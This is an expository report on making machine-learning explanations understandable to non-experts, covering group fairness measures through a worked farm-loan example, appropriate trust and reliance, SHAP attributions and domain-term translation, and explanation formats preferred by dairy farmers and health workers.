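# Explaining machine-learning predictions to non-experts: understanding, and trust in fairness between groups

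## What group fairness and appropriate trust mean

A machine-learning model is a computer program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Lenders use such models to decide who gets credit, insurers use them to price policies, and farm-software firms use them to forecast yields or advise growers on irrigation. Most people affected by the results have no training in statistics. To help them, the model's provider may add an explanation, which is a sentence, chart or list giving the reasons behind a prediction. The provider is the firm, lender or agency that builds or runs the model and is responsible for it.

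Providers often hope that explanations will win trust, which is a sensible aim only if the model deserves it. A farmer who comes to believe that a biased model is fair may be worse off, because they lose a reason to complain. It therefore matters what it means for a model to treat groups fairly, and what it means to trust it to the right degree.

### A lender, a model and 1,000 farmers

Suppose 1,000 farmers apply for loans from a lender that leaves the decision to a model. The model takes a few inputs, called features, for each farmer: a satellite reading of how green the fields are, the number of late repayments in past years, and the size of the loan requested. It uses these to predict whether the farmer will repay. The lender approves every farmer predicted to repay and refuses the rest. In this example, a farmer is creditworthy if they would in fact repay.

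| | Large farms | Smallholders |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Creditworthy | 420 | 200 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 378 | 140 |
| Not creditworthy | 180 | 200 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 36 | 40 |
| All approved | 414 | 180 |

No real lender could fill in every row, because a lender learns whether someone repays only after making the loan. The 60 creditworthy smallholders it refused would never appear in its records as mistakes. An invented case can include who would have repaid.

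Anti-discrimination laws list characteristics, such as sex, age and ethnicity, that should not count against people. These are called protected attributes. Britain's Equality Act does not list farm size, but lay people may want to check features that the law does not protect. In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), 26 people without AI expertise assessed the fairness of a credit-rating model and wanted to check far more features than the legally protected ones. In the farm-loan case, farm size takes the place of an attribute such as sex or ethnicity.

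Leaving farm size out of the model, as the lender has done here, does not ensure fairness between groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that other features can carry the same information. Smallholders ask for smaller loans, so loan size largely reveals farm size. A feature that correlates in this way with a protected attribute or group membership is called a proxy. If the lender did include farm size, it could itself be a proxy for sex in a district where women mostly work the smaller plots.

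### Three measures of the same model

Group fairness requires that some stated rate be equal, or nearly equal, between groups. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people get similar predictions, whatever group they belong to. Whether a model meets the standard of group fairness depends on which rate is compared. Luo and colleagues cite a count of 109 fairness metrics in the literature, more than 20 of them in wide use, but three are enough to show the difficulty.

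Demographic parity, or statistical parity, compares the share of each group that gets a favourable decision. The lender approves 414 of 600 large farms (69%) and 180 of 400 smallholders (45%), so the demographic parity gap is 24 percentage points. Under a rule of thumb from American employment practice, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this rule as now a general convention in fairness research. The smallholders' rate is about 65% of the large farms' rate, well below the four-fifths threshold. The 24-point gap also exceeds the ten points that experts widely accept, according to Luo and colleagues. Their lay participants mostly wanted stricter limits.

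Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced with loans as their example, compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The lender approves 378 of 420 creditworthy large farms (90%) and 140 of 200 creditworthy smallholders (70%), so the equal opportunity gap is 20 percentage points. A creditworthy smallholder has a 30% risk of being wrongly refused, compared with 10% for a creditworthy large farmer.

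Predictive equality looks at everybody else, the applicants who would not repay. The lender mistakenly approves 36 of 180 among the large farms and 40 of 200 among the smallholders. That is 20% in both groups, and the gap is zero. (A model that meets equal opportunity and predictive equality together satisfies equalized odds. This one does not.)

The lender is even-handed by predictive equality but not by the other two measures. If it published only its predictive equality result, it would be telling the truth, but readers would not learn about the 60 smallholders it wrongly refused.

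People disagree about which gap deserves more weight. Hardt and colleagues make two criticisms of demographic parity, and the farm-loan figures support both. To raise the smallholders' approval rate to 69%, the lender would have to approve 96 more of them, but any 96 would satisfy the measure. The lender could choose them all from the 160 who would not repay and leave the 60 wrongful refusals uncorrected. A model that made no errors would also fail the test, because it would approve exactly the creditworthy applicants, who make up 70% of the large farms and 50% of the smallholders.

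Lenders can compute demographic parity without knowing who would have repaid. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks use it, including the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. An outsider can check it from the list of approvals. Equal opportunity comes closer to the wrong a refused farmer would complain of, but it needs a reliable record of who qualifies, which is hardest to obtain for the people the lender turned away.

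### Why the measures cannot all come out equal

The share of a group that truly qualifies is its base rate: here 70% for large farms and 50% for smallholders. Approvals in any group come partly from people who qualify and partly from people who do not, so

approval rate = base rate × (approval rate among the creditworthy) + (1 − base rate) × (approval rate among the rest).

For large farms this gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and for smallholders 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. If the lender repairs the model so that it also approves 90% of creditworthy smallholders, and nothing else changes, equal opportunity and predictive equality both hold. The smallholders' approval rate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which still leaves a gap of 14 points. So 10 of the original 24 points came from the model's worse treatment of creditworthy smallholders, and 14 came from the difference in base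 rates.

Bargh and colleagues prove in general that when both error rates match across groups, the gap between the groups' approval rates equals the difference in their base rates multiplied by the difference between the approval rates for qualified and unqualified people. Here that is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it no better than random selection.

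A similar conflict arises over the share of approved farmers who go on to repay, which is 91% for large farms (378 of 414) and 78% for smallholders (140 of 180). The repair would raise the smallholders' share only to 82%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation behind this conflict while studying COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a score that met Northpointe's criterion had to show some imbalance of the kind ProPublica reported. The exceptions,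 such as a model that never errs, are of little practical help.

Adjusting the data so that the base rates match may only hide a disparity between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026) on hiring data, in which the usual measures appeared to show parity after such an adjustment, but a comparison with audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%. Fairness is, as Chouldechova remarks, a social and ethical concept, so someone has to choose the measure and defend that choice on more than statistical grounds.

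### Trust that fits its object

Trust is an attitude, roughly an expectation that a person or system will do what we rely on them to do when the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is a property of the person or system being trusted. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and found many competing definitions of appropriate trust. They proposed that trust is appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. People over-trust a system when they believe it is more trustworthy than it is, and under-trust it when they believe it is less so.

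A sharper definition in their collection ties trust to a "contract", meaning a specific thing the system is supposed to deliver. Under this definition, trust is appropriate when a person's estimate of how likely the system is to deliver matches the real probability. This is useful because it requires naming the contract. "I trust the lender's system" could refer to at least four things, and the right amount of trust differs for each.

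One object of trust is the prediction about an individual farmer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, separated trust in a single prediction from trust in a model, and much later work follows them. Appropriate trust in a prediction is confidence that matches the chance that the prediction is right. That chance is 91% when the lender approves a large farm and 78% when it approves a smallholder, so an approval letter deserves less confidence when it goes to a smallholder. Of the 220 smallholders refused, 160 would not have repaid, so these refusals are right 73% of the time. A farmer who knows her own books well has reason to adjust her confidence up or down from these averages.

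Trust can also concern the model's accuracy. The model is right about 822 of the 1,000 applicants: 87% of the large farms and 75% of the smallholders. Appropriate trust here means expecting the share of correct predictions that the model will achieve on the applicants in question. A good test score does not guarantee that share. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on held-out examples, but it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Anyone who expected 94% accuracy on posts from elsewhere would have expected far too much.

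People can also trust a model to be fair between groups, and appropriate trust then needs a more specific definition. Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, say that a good explanation should lead people to rate a system as fair when it is fair and as unfair when it is not. But the farm-loan model is fair by predictive equality and unfair by equal opportunity, so we can't say how much people should trust its fairness until someone names the measure. Schoeffer and Kuehl accept this, and the experiment they propose sets demographic parity as the standard and checks that participants care about it. Trust in fairness is therefore appropriate when people's beliefs about the gap between specified groups, on a specified measure, match its actual size.

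People who call a decision unfair may be judging things that approval rates don't measure. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) point to consistent procedure, respectful treatment and the right to contest a decision. They also expect trust in the developer or institution to shape these judgments, but their framework is at an early stage and they have not yet tested it.

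Users also place trust in a system's provider. Söllner (2020), in *Same Same But Different?*, surveyed 234 students while their university introduced a new information system, and found only a low correlation between trust in the system and trust in its provider. Trust in the system mattered for use, and trust in the provider mattered for loyalty. Trust in a provider rests on its ability, benevolence and integrity, while trust in a system rests on its performance, helpfulness and predictability. The qualities listed for a system don't include fairness between groups. The closest quality is the provider's integrity, so users with no separate idea of a model's fairness may well judge it by their opinion of the provider. Trust in a provider is appropriate when it matches the provider's actual competence, good will and honesty, including how the provider responds when it learns of a gap between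 groups.

Students judging campus software are in a different situation from farmers judging a lender, but other work also suggests that people can make such distinctions. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites evidence that users give meaningful separate ratings to a human professional, an AI system and the two working together.

A farmer can be right about one of the four and wrong about another. One of the 140 creditworthy smallholders who were approved is right to trust her own prediction. If she concludes that the model treats smallholders as well as anyone, she is wrong by 20 points. One of the 60 creditworthy smallholders who were refused is right to distrust his. He may decide that the model is worthless, which is under-trust, since its predictions are correct for four in five applicants. He may also decide that it is harder on creditworthy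 smallholders, which is true, but he is right partly by luck. The model also refused 42 creditworthy large farmers, and he cannot tell from a single refusal which group fares worse. Mehrotra and colleagues reserve the term *warranted* for trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. Their example of trust that may be appropriate but not warranted is a shopper's trust in a website because it looks polished. A lender may deserve more trust than its model if it publishes the 20-point gap and sends every refused smallholder's file to a second reader.

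### Reliance, and who is doing the relying

Reliance is what a person does with a prediction, whereas trust is an attitude. The two differ often enough that questionnaires about trust cannot replace observing behaviour. Research that *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) draws on found that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI systems but not how much they trusted them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. For example, if a smallholder has only one lender in reach, taking the loan tells us little about what the smallholder thinks of the lender's model. One definition in Mehrotra and colleagues' collection blurs the distinction by measuring "appropriate trust" as the share of tasks on which people follow correct predictions and reject wrong ones,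 which is a measure of reliance.

For Raees and Papangelis, appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. This definition suits someone who uses a model to make decisions. Suppose the lender hires a loan officer who sees each prediction and makes the final decision. Ideally, the officer follows the 822 correct predictions and overrides the 178 wrong ones. Following a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and overriding a correct one is under-reliance. An officer who follows every prediction gets 82% of the decisions right without exercising any judgment, and Raees and Papangelis don't count that as appropriate reliance.

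The farmer is subject to the decision and has no advice to accept or override, but can take the loan, contest a refusal or look for another lender. Schoeffer and Kuehl note that the standard list of goals for explanations comes from research on people in the officer's position and omits fairness, presumably because the stakes are higher for the people affected by the decision. The officer wants to catch errors, while the farmer wants to know why the loan was refused and whether that was fair, so an explanation that helps one may do little for the other.

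The same person can hold both roles. A grower who times a harvest by a yield forecast uses one model to make a decision, then becomes the subject of another when applying for a loan the same week. Studies test both roles, and a finding about one may not apply to the other. Some participants fit neither role exactly. In the experiment that Schoeffer and Kuehl propose, participants would read about a stranger who was refused a loan and judge the system that made the decision, with no loan of their own at stake.

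## Domain terms or the model's own features

The provider of an explanation can describe what produced a prediction using either the model's own features or domain attributes. Developers pick features that help the model predict, and many of them mean little to a farmer. Domain attributes are properties that people already reason with in their work, such as the condition of a crop. One domain attribute may combine several features.

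The choice matters most for explanations that use feature attributions, which are numbers measuring how much each feature raised or lowered one prediction from the average.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP is a common way to compute feature attributions. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published it in 2017. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. In SHAP, the features take the place of the people, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction.

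Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that repayment is more likely. The average score is 0.60, and one farmer gets 0.45. The model uses five features: a satellite vegetation reading from early in the season, another from later on, rainfall, repayment record and distance to the nearest market.

The calculation starts with none of the farmer's features known, so her expected score is the average, 0.60. The program then adds her five features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected score. Once all five are included, the expected score equals the model's prediction, 0.45.

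A feature's effect depends on when the program adds it, because features overlap. A field that looks pale early in the season usually looks pale later too. Suppose that adding the early reading first lowers the expected score by 0.11, and adding the later reading then lowers it by only 0.02. In the opposite order, the later reading lowers the score by 0.08 and the early one by 0.05. SHAP averages over the orders, so the early reading gets −0.08 (the average of −0.11 and −0.05) and the later one gets −0.05 (the average of −0.02 and −0.08). This example assumes that the other three features don't change the effects of these two readings. In general, SHAP averages over all 120 possible orders of the five features.

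| | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | | 0.60 |
| Early vegetation reading | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| Later vegetation reading | −0.05 | 0.47 |
| Rainfall | +0.03 | 0.50 |
| Repayment record | +0.06 | 0.56 |
| Distance to market | −0.11 | 0.45 |

The contributions always add up to the prediction. The changes sum to the same total in every order, here −0.15, so their averages do too.

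Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, give the general formula. For feature j in a model with M features, the contribution is

φ(j) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ].

Here S is any set of features that leaves out j, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the expected score when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j, and the second is the change in expected score from adding j. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a weighted average of what a player (here, a feature) adds to every possible subset of the other players. With five features there are 16 such subsets. With 50 there are about 560 trillion, so software usually estimates the values or uses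 shortcuts that work for one type of model.

The "expected score when only some features are known" can be defined in two ways. Jullum and colleagues average over cases that share the known values, so rainfall gets some credit for what it reveals about vegetation. Other versions of SHAP fill in the missing features without regard to the known ones, which is easier to compute but ignores the links between features. The two definitions can therefore give different lists of contributions for the same farmer and model.

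### Combining features into attributes

Both vegetation readings concern the state of the crop, so the lender can add their contributions together and rewrite the farmer's list in domain attributes: crop condition −0.13, rainfall +0.03, repayment record +0.06 and location −0.11. The total is still −0.15, but the largest contribution is now crop condition instead of distance to market. Jullum and colleagues point out that when features are closely related, their joint contribution gets spread among them, so one strong influence can appear as several weak ones. Grouping the features combines those contributions into one figure.

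Much of the case for domain terms comes from work with child-welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Their county was introducing a model that used 461 features to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors and built *Sibyl*, a tool that displayed SHAP contributions. The model's features confused people even though it was a regression, a type of model generally considered easy to interpret. A child's age appeared once as a number and again as a set of yes-or-no features, one for each age band, so an age band could have a large contribution while the age itself had none.

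The team merged such features into one category and summed their contributions. They replaced "child has siblings: false" with "the child has no siblings". They also replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "risk factors" and "protective factors", terms the screeners already used. The old labels were confusing because a "positive" contribution raised the risk score, which is bad news to a screener.

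Better wording solves only part of the problem, because sometimes the trouble lies in what the model uses. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on this and four other projects to separate several properties that people tend to treat as one. A feature is readable if it uses words its audience knows, understandable if it refers to something in the real world that they can reason about, and meaningful if they have some reason to think it is related to the outcome. One expert could read that two parents had missing dates of birth, but could not imagine why this would lower a child's risk.

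Domain terms can also be more specific than the model's features. Security analysts in one of these projects found the original network logs more useful than the summary statistics the model used, because they needed to investigate particular entries. A grower might likewise prefer a date and a field number to "crop condition".

Grouping features can also hide strong effects that cancel out. Suppose another farmer's repayment record combines loans repaid in full, which contribute +0.10, with late repayments, which contribute −0.09. The explanation would show "repayment record: +0.01", and he would conclude that his record hardly counted, when both parts had strong effects. If the lender had recorded a late repayment by mistake, the combined figure would hide the entry most worth checking. A lender can avoid this by showing the features separately whenever their contributions have opposite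 signs.

The more features a group contains, the harder it can be to tell which of them affected a prediction. Jullum and colleagues illustrate grouping with a model that predicts car-insurance claims from 23 features. Their "track record" group, which raised the predicted risk of a driver with ten penalty points and a revoked licence, is easy to understand. But "personal information" covers 13 features, including income, gender, marital status and distance to work. A customer who learns that personal information raised the prediction cannot tell whether the cause was a long commute or gender. Jullum and colleagues accept that grouping can disguise the contributions of single features. They think the benefits far outweigh this when a model has many features, but that argument is weaker for a model with five.

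Adding up the contributions in a group doesn't always give the contribution of the group treated as one unit. Suppose part of a model's score depends on the two vegetation readings and rainfall acting together. Knowing only one or two of them leaves the expected score unchanged, but knowing all three lowers it by 0.12. SHAP divides this reduction equally, giving −0.04 to each, so the two readings sum to −0.08. If the program instead treats the two readings as one unit, SHAP divides the reduction between that unit and rainfall, giving −0.06 to each. Rainfall's contribution therefore changes from −0.04 to −0.06, although the model and the weather are the same.

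Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Real data rarely meet these conditions. In their simulations with linear models, the two sets of values differed more as features in different groups became more correlated. They recommend treating the group as one unit, which keeps the properties that justify Shapley values. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) argues similarly that when developers have split a category into yes-or-no features, as with the age bands in Colorado, the sum of the parts' values generally differs from the value of the original category. Both methods return the right total, so a reader can't tell which one the provider used.

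### Three routes to domain terms

A developer can restrict a model to features that people understand. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire in which people from the intended audience rate each feature. The average of their ratings is the feature's understandability score. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to build models on two public datasets, one on telecoms customers who might switch provider and one on medical measurements that predict whether someone smokes. For each dataset, the researchers shortlisted the eight or nine most informative features and kept the five that people understood best. A comparison model used the five most informative features, regardless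 of understandability.

In the medical data, selecting for understandable features replaced two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine, with age and weight. Accuracy, averaged over smokers and non-smokers, was almost the same, at 75.5% with the understandable features and 75.4% with the most informative ones. Limiting the model to five features lowered accuracy more, since a model with all 24 reached about 83%. There was no such loss on the telecoms data. A lender that uses this method should therefore compare its short model with the full one as well as with another short model.

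Developers can keep the original model and translate its attributions afterwards. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) built Pyreal, software that does this. Their example is a model of Californian house prices, in which income appears as 1.23 and location as a latitude and a longitude. Pyreal turns these into an income of $34,231 and the name of a neighbourhood. Converting the income back to dollars doesn't change its contribution. For categories split into yes-or-no features, Pyreal sums the contributions, with the complication described above. Some steps can't be reversed. If a developer has averaged several readings into one feature, no software can divide that feature's contribution among the original readings.

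A language model can also do the translating. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) sends OpenAI's GPT the SHAP values and plot, a plain name and description for each feature, the prediction model's purpose, and the reader's language and level of expertise. GPT then writes an explanation to go with the plot.

The most thorough approach is to build a model that works in human concepts. A concept bottleneck model first takes the raw input, usually an image, and predicts concepts that people have defined. It then predicts the outcome from those concepts. A lender's version might take satellite images, estimate whether the crop is healthy and whether the fields are waterlogged, and use those estimates to score the loan. Users can correct a concept that the model got wrong and see how the prediction changes. The drawback is that someone must label the concepts in thousands of training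 examples. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) used skin-disease images that came with 48 clinical concepts chosen by dermatologists, of which only 22 occurred often enough to keep.

### Whether domain terms help, and whom

Most tests have asked people which explanation they prefer or how clear they find it. Rossberg and colleagues did both, using short texts that named the features behind a prediction. In one test, 59 people rated explanations from both kinds of model on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations using the understandable features scored about one point higher on the telecoms data and 0.1 higher on the medical data, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a second test, 60 people saw two explanations of the same case side by side and picked the one they understood better.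 They chose the understandable version in 185 of 300 comparisons on the telecoms data and 200 of 300 on the medical data. After adjusting for differences between participants, the estimated probabilities of choosing it were 64.5% and 71.6%, both significantly above chance.

The two results are compatible. People used the rating scale so differently from one another that the variation hid a small effect. A forced choice removes that variation, but it also makes people choose even when they have almost no preference. The results support a modest preference for familiar features. They don't show that people understood the predictions any better, because no one tested their understanding.

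The tests of translated attributions let us compare different kinds of users. In the Pyreal study, 94 people rated the usefulness of SHAP charts from 1 to 5. They saw the model's own features for one dataset and translated features for another. Dwiyanti and colleagues asked seven people to rate how well they understood explanations of a model that predicts liver disease.

| Participants | Model's features or plot alone | Domain version |
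|---|---|---|
| Pyreal: little experience with data (28) | 2.40 | 3.06 |
| Pyreal: more experience with data (36) | 3.01 | 2.73 |
| Pyreal: real-estate workers (30) | 2.72 | 2.88 |
| ContextualSHAP: lay people (5) | 1.55 | 3.28 |
| ContextualSHAP: doctors (2) | 3.25 | 4.20 |

People with little experience of data gained most from the translation, while those used to working with data preferred the original. In the ContextualSHAP study, part of the gain came from having any text at all. A generic explanation of the plot raised lay people's average rating from 1.55 to 2.64, and the contextual version added another 0.64. The doctors rated the generic text at 3.9 and said they preferred brevity to elaboration. The study included only five lay people and two doctors, so these averages can only suggest a pattern.

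A farmer applying for a loan resembles the real-estate workers more than the lay participants, because she knows her own trade well and may know little about statistics. The real-estate workers gained only 0.16 points. Some of them misread even the translated charts. One person could not see why a house would have 190 bedrooms, when each prediction was for a block of houses. Familiar words can make this sort of error easier, because people may assume the words describe the situation they know.

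Revising an explanation more times does not always improve it. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict rice yields from records of 28 fields in Fukushima, Japan. They gave the SHAP plot to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it to write advice for farmers. In each of ten further rounds, the language model wrote code for extra analyses, received the results and revised its advice. Twelve crop scientists, who did not know which round each version came from, then scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including clarity, practicality and scientific credibility.

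The average score rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 at round three, then fell to 2.64 by round ten. The early gains came mainly from more specific advice. The first version recommended shallow flooding in hot periods, and the third-round version gave temperatures and water depths. Later versions became longer and more abstract. The scientists did not rate the SHAP plot itself, so their scores only compare the versions with each other. They also judged on behalf of farmers, none of whom took part.

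None of these studies tested people with questions about the model that had right and wrong answers, so the effect of domain terms on measured understanding is unknown. The closest thing to evidence is the comments from Pyreal's participants with little data experience. Of the 23 who said what made a chart of the model's own features less useful, 21 complained that they couldn't understand the features or their values. Translated features drew seven complaints about the model's reasoning, such as that income had too much influence on the price, compared with one for the original charts. People who can criticise a model's reasoning have presumably understood some of it. Comprehension checks, which the report discusses along with the choice of display, would test this directly.

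Evidence on people's decisions comes mainly from concept models. Furby and colleagues had 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. Some participants saw only the suggested move, and others also saw the concepts. Seeing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Participants who saw the concepts also agreed with the model more often. Both effects were only just significant, on one-tailed tests, which are more lenient than two-tailed tests.

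Letting people change the concepts added little. Fewer than half of those who could change them did. They agreed with the model more often afterwards, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Furby and colleagues conclude that some of the added trust was misplaced. In a parallel study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images each. Accuracy was 78.6% among those who changed concepts and 78.0% among those who didn't. All 12 saw the concepts, so the study cannot show whether seeing them helped.

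The blackjack result is the best evidence that domain terms improve decisions, but it is indirect. It compares showing people concepts with showing them no explanation, whereas the lender needs to know whether domain attributes work better than the model's own features. It also comes from a game in which the concepts are exact and visible on the table. The child-welfare study was closer to real work, and its 13 screeners found the list of contributions helpful in 92% of their case reviews. But Zytek and colleagues used synthetic data with no real outcomes, so they could not measure whether the screeners' decisions improved.

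A lender or a farm-software firm has reason to use domain terms with customers who have little experience with data, because those customers find them clearer. The evidence doesn't show that the terms will help customers understand the model or make better decisions. Specialists' preferences varied from study to study, so explanations need to be tested with them separately.

### When a familiar word misstates the model

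Critics can object that a translated explanation describes something the model never computed. The lender's model uses two satellite readings of greenness, not a measure of crop condition. The readings may be low because the crop is failing, because the farmer planted late or because cloud spoiled the image. "Crop condition: −0.13" presents only the first of these causes as the basis for the prediction. A farmer with a healthy but late crop would dispute an assessment that the model did not make, while a farmer whose crop did fail might accept the explanation without asking about the images.

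Zytek and colleagues found this tension in Colorado and described it with two terms from earlier research. An explanation has fidelity if it describes the model correctly, and accuracy if it is true of the world. The screeners mostly wanted accuracy, meaning information about the child they were assessing, in terms they already used. An explanation can provide this and still describe the model incorrectly. The Pyreal study measured only whether people found its translations useful, not whether the translations still described the model correctly.

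Language models make the drift easier. In the liver-disease example, GPT added that alcohol use might be the cause of a high level of one enzyme, but the SHAP value shows only that the enzyme level raised the predicted risk. Dwiyanti and colleagues also found that GPT sometimes confused the symbols for the average prediction and the patient's own prediction, so they added definitions to their instructions. The rice advice went further beyond the model, with later versions discussing costs and returns although the data contained no economic information. The crop scientists gave those versions higher marks for it. Even the well-liked version from round three advised farmers on water depth. That may be sound agronomy, but it doesn't explain the model's prediction, because water depth was not among the model's 37 features.

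Building the concepts into the model does not entirely remove the problem. When Furby and colleagues' participants changed concepts, they usually made them more accurate, but the model's final prediction often did not improve. Only 14 of the dermatology participants' 93 changes altered the predicted diagnosis, because the model used the same terms as the doctors but weighted them differently.

Defenders of domain terms can reply that every attribution summarizes the computation, including one that uses the model's original features. SHAP values are averages over hypothetical orders of adding features, and they change with the convention for filling in missing ones. It is therefore more useful to compare the errors that different summaries cause. A reader who cannot interpret "median income: 1.23" learns nothing from its fidelity to the model, and converting it to $34,231 loses no information.

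This reply works for translations that only change units, decode a value or add up related parts. It fails when the new term adds a claim about the world, as "crop condition" does. The lender can keep most of the benefit by describing the measurements themselves in familiar words: "Two satellite readings of how green your fields were lowered your score by 0.13." A farmer can understand this without knowing machine learning, and one who planted late can see what to dispute.

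## How much to show, and in what form

A provider must decide how many reasons to give for a prediction and whether to present them as sentences, a chart, a rule or something else. It can start by asking users, but the explanation they ask for may not help them understand the prediction or notice a mistake.

### What dairy farmers ask for

Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, surveyed 40 German dairy farmers about software that advises on feeding, breeding and animal health. For each area, the farmers read an example of the software's advice with five explanations of varying detail, and picked the one that suited them best. They also chose among five statements about how the software would handle their data. The researchers then used a clustering program to group farmers who gave similar answers, and described a typical member of each of the five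 resulting groups using its average age, herd size and experience.

| Type | Share | Typical member | Reasons wanted for advice | Detail wanted on data privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefree power-user | 12.5% | Aged 29, 90 cows, degree in agriculture, uses digital systems daily | Detailed | Little |
| Detail-oriented privacy-skeptic | 25% | Aged 39, 50 cows, uses them almost daily | Detailed | Full |
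| Minimalist | 17.5% | Aged 35, 50 cows, uses them several times a month | Few | Little |
| Pragmatist | 20% | Aged 44, 110 cows, uses them several times a week | Moderate, if useful for action | Basic |
| Selective privacy-skeptic | 25% | Aged 62, 70 cows, uses them weekly | Moderate for breeding and health, none for feeding | Full |

Half of the farmers wanted full information about their data, which an explanation of a prediction does not normally include. The selective privacy-skeptics wanted reasons only in areas where they lacked experience. A loan applicant might likewise need little explanation of her repayment record but much more explanation of a satellite reading.

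Women wanted more technical detail about feeding than men did. Farmers who used digital systems often or had used them for longer also wanted more, while those who felt confident with such systems wanted less. The result for age is unclear because Girmay and colleagues write that older farmers wanted more of this detail, but the correlation they report is negative (−0.34), which means less. The researchers compared eight traits with six preferences. Seven of the 48 pairs were statistically significant, and two or three would be expected by chance. A provider would do better to let farmers choose the level of detail than to guess it from their age or sex.

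Software firms may also guess wrongly how users will respond to an explanation. In *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, Girmay and Möhrle (2025) asked 14 dairy farmers to rate four ways of explaining a cow's risk of mastitis, an udder infection. They also asked 13 people who work for dairy-software companies to estimate how farmers would respond. One format described the cow's condition in sentences, another was a checklist of whether each measurement was in the healthy range, a third compared the cow with the rest of the herd, and the fourth was a time series of her measurements over recent days or weeks. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

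| Format | Easy to understand: farmers | Easy to understand: software staff's estimate | Trust: farmers | Trust: software staff's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Checklist of rules | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Herd comparison | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Time series | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Six of the 13 software staff thought the checklist would suit farmers best, but the farmers preferred the time series, because changes in an individual animal matter most when they decide on treatment. Yet they gave it the lowest median trust rating of the four formats, and Girmay and Möhrle could not explain why. Perhaps the farmers valued the graphs as evidence for their own judgment without becoming more willing to accept the software's assessment. With only 14 farmers, a few unusual answers could also have moved the median. No format was clearly best, and several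 farmers asked for a way to switch between them.

### Low literacy, speech and local language

All these farmers could complete an online survey, and most used digital systems regularly. In *The role of explainability in AI for agriculture*, Girmay argues that smallholders in low- and middle-income countries particularly need explanations suited to them. The most detailed evidence from such countries comes from health care.

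Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, interviewed 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, India. All were women, 80% had at most a high-school education, and most had never heard of AI. Each used a mock app to photograph a doll that the researchers had coloured yellow, and the app gave a preset verdict on the severity of the "baby's" jaundice. It then explained the verdict with two pictures, based on SHAP and on LIME, another attribution method, in which coloured patches marked the parts of the body that had counted most towards the verdict.

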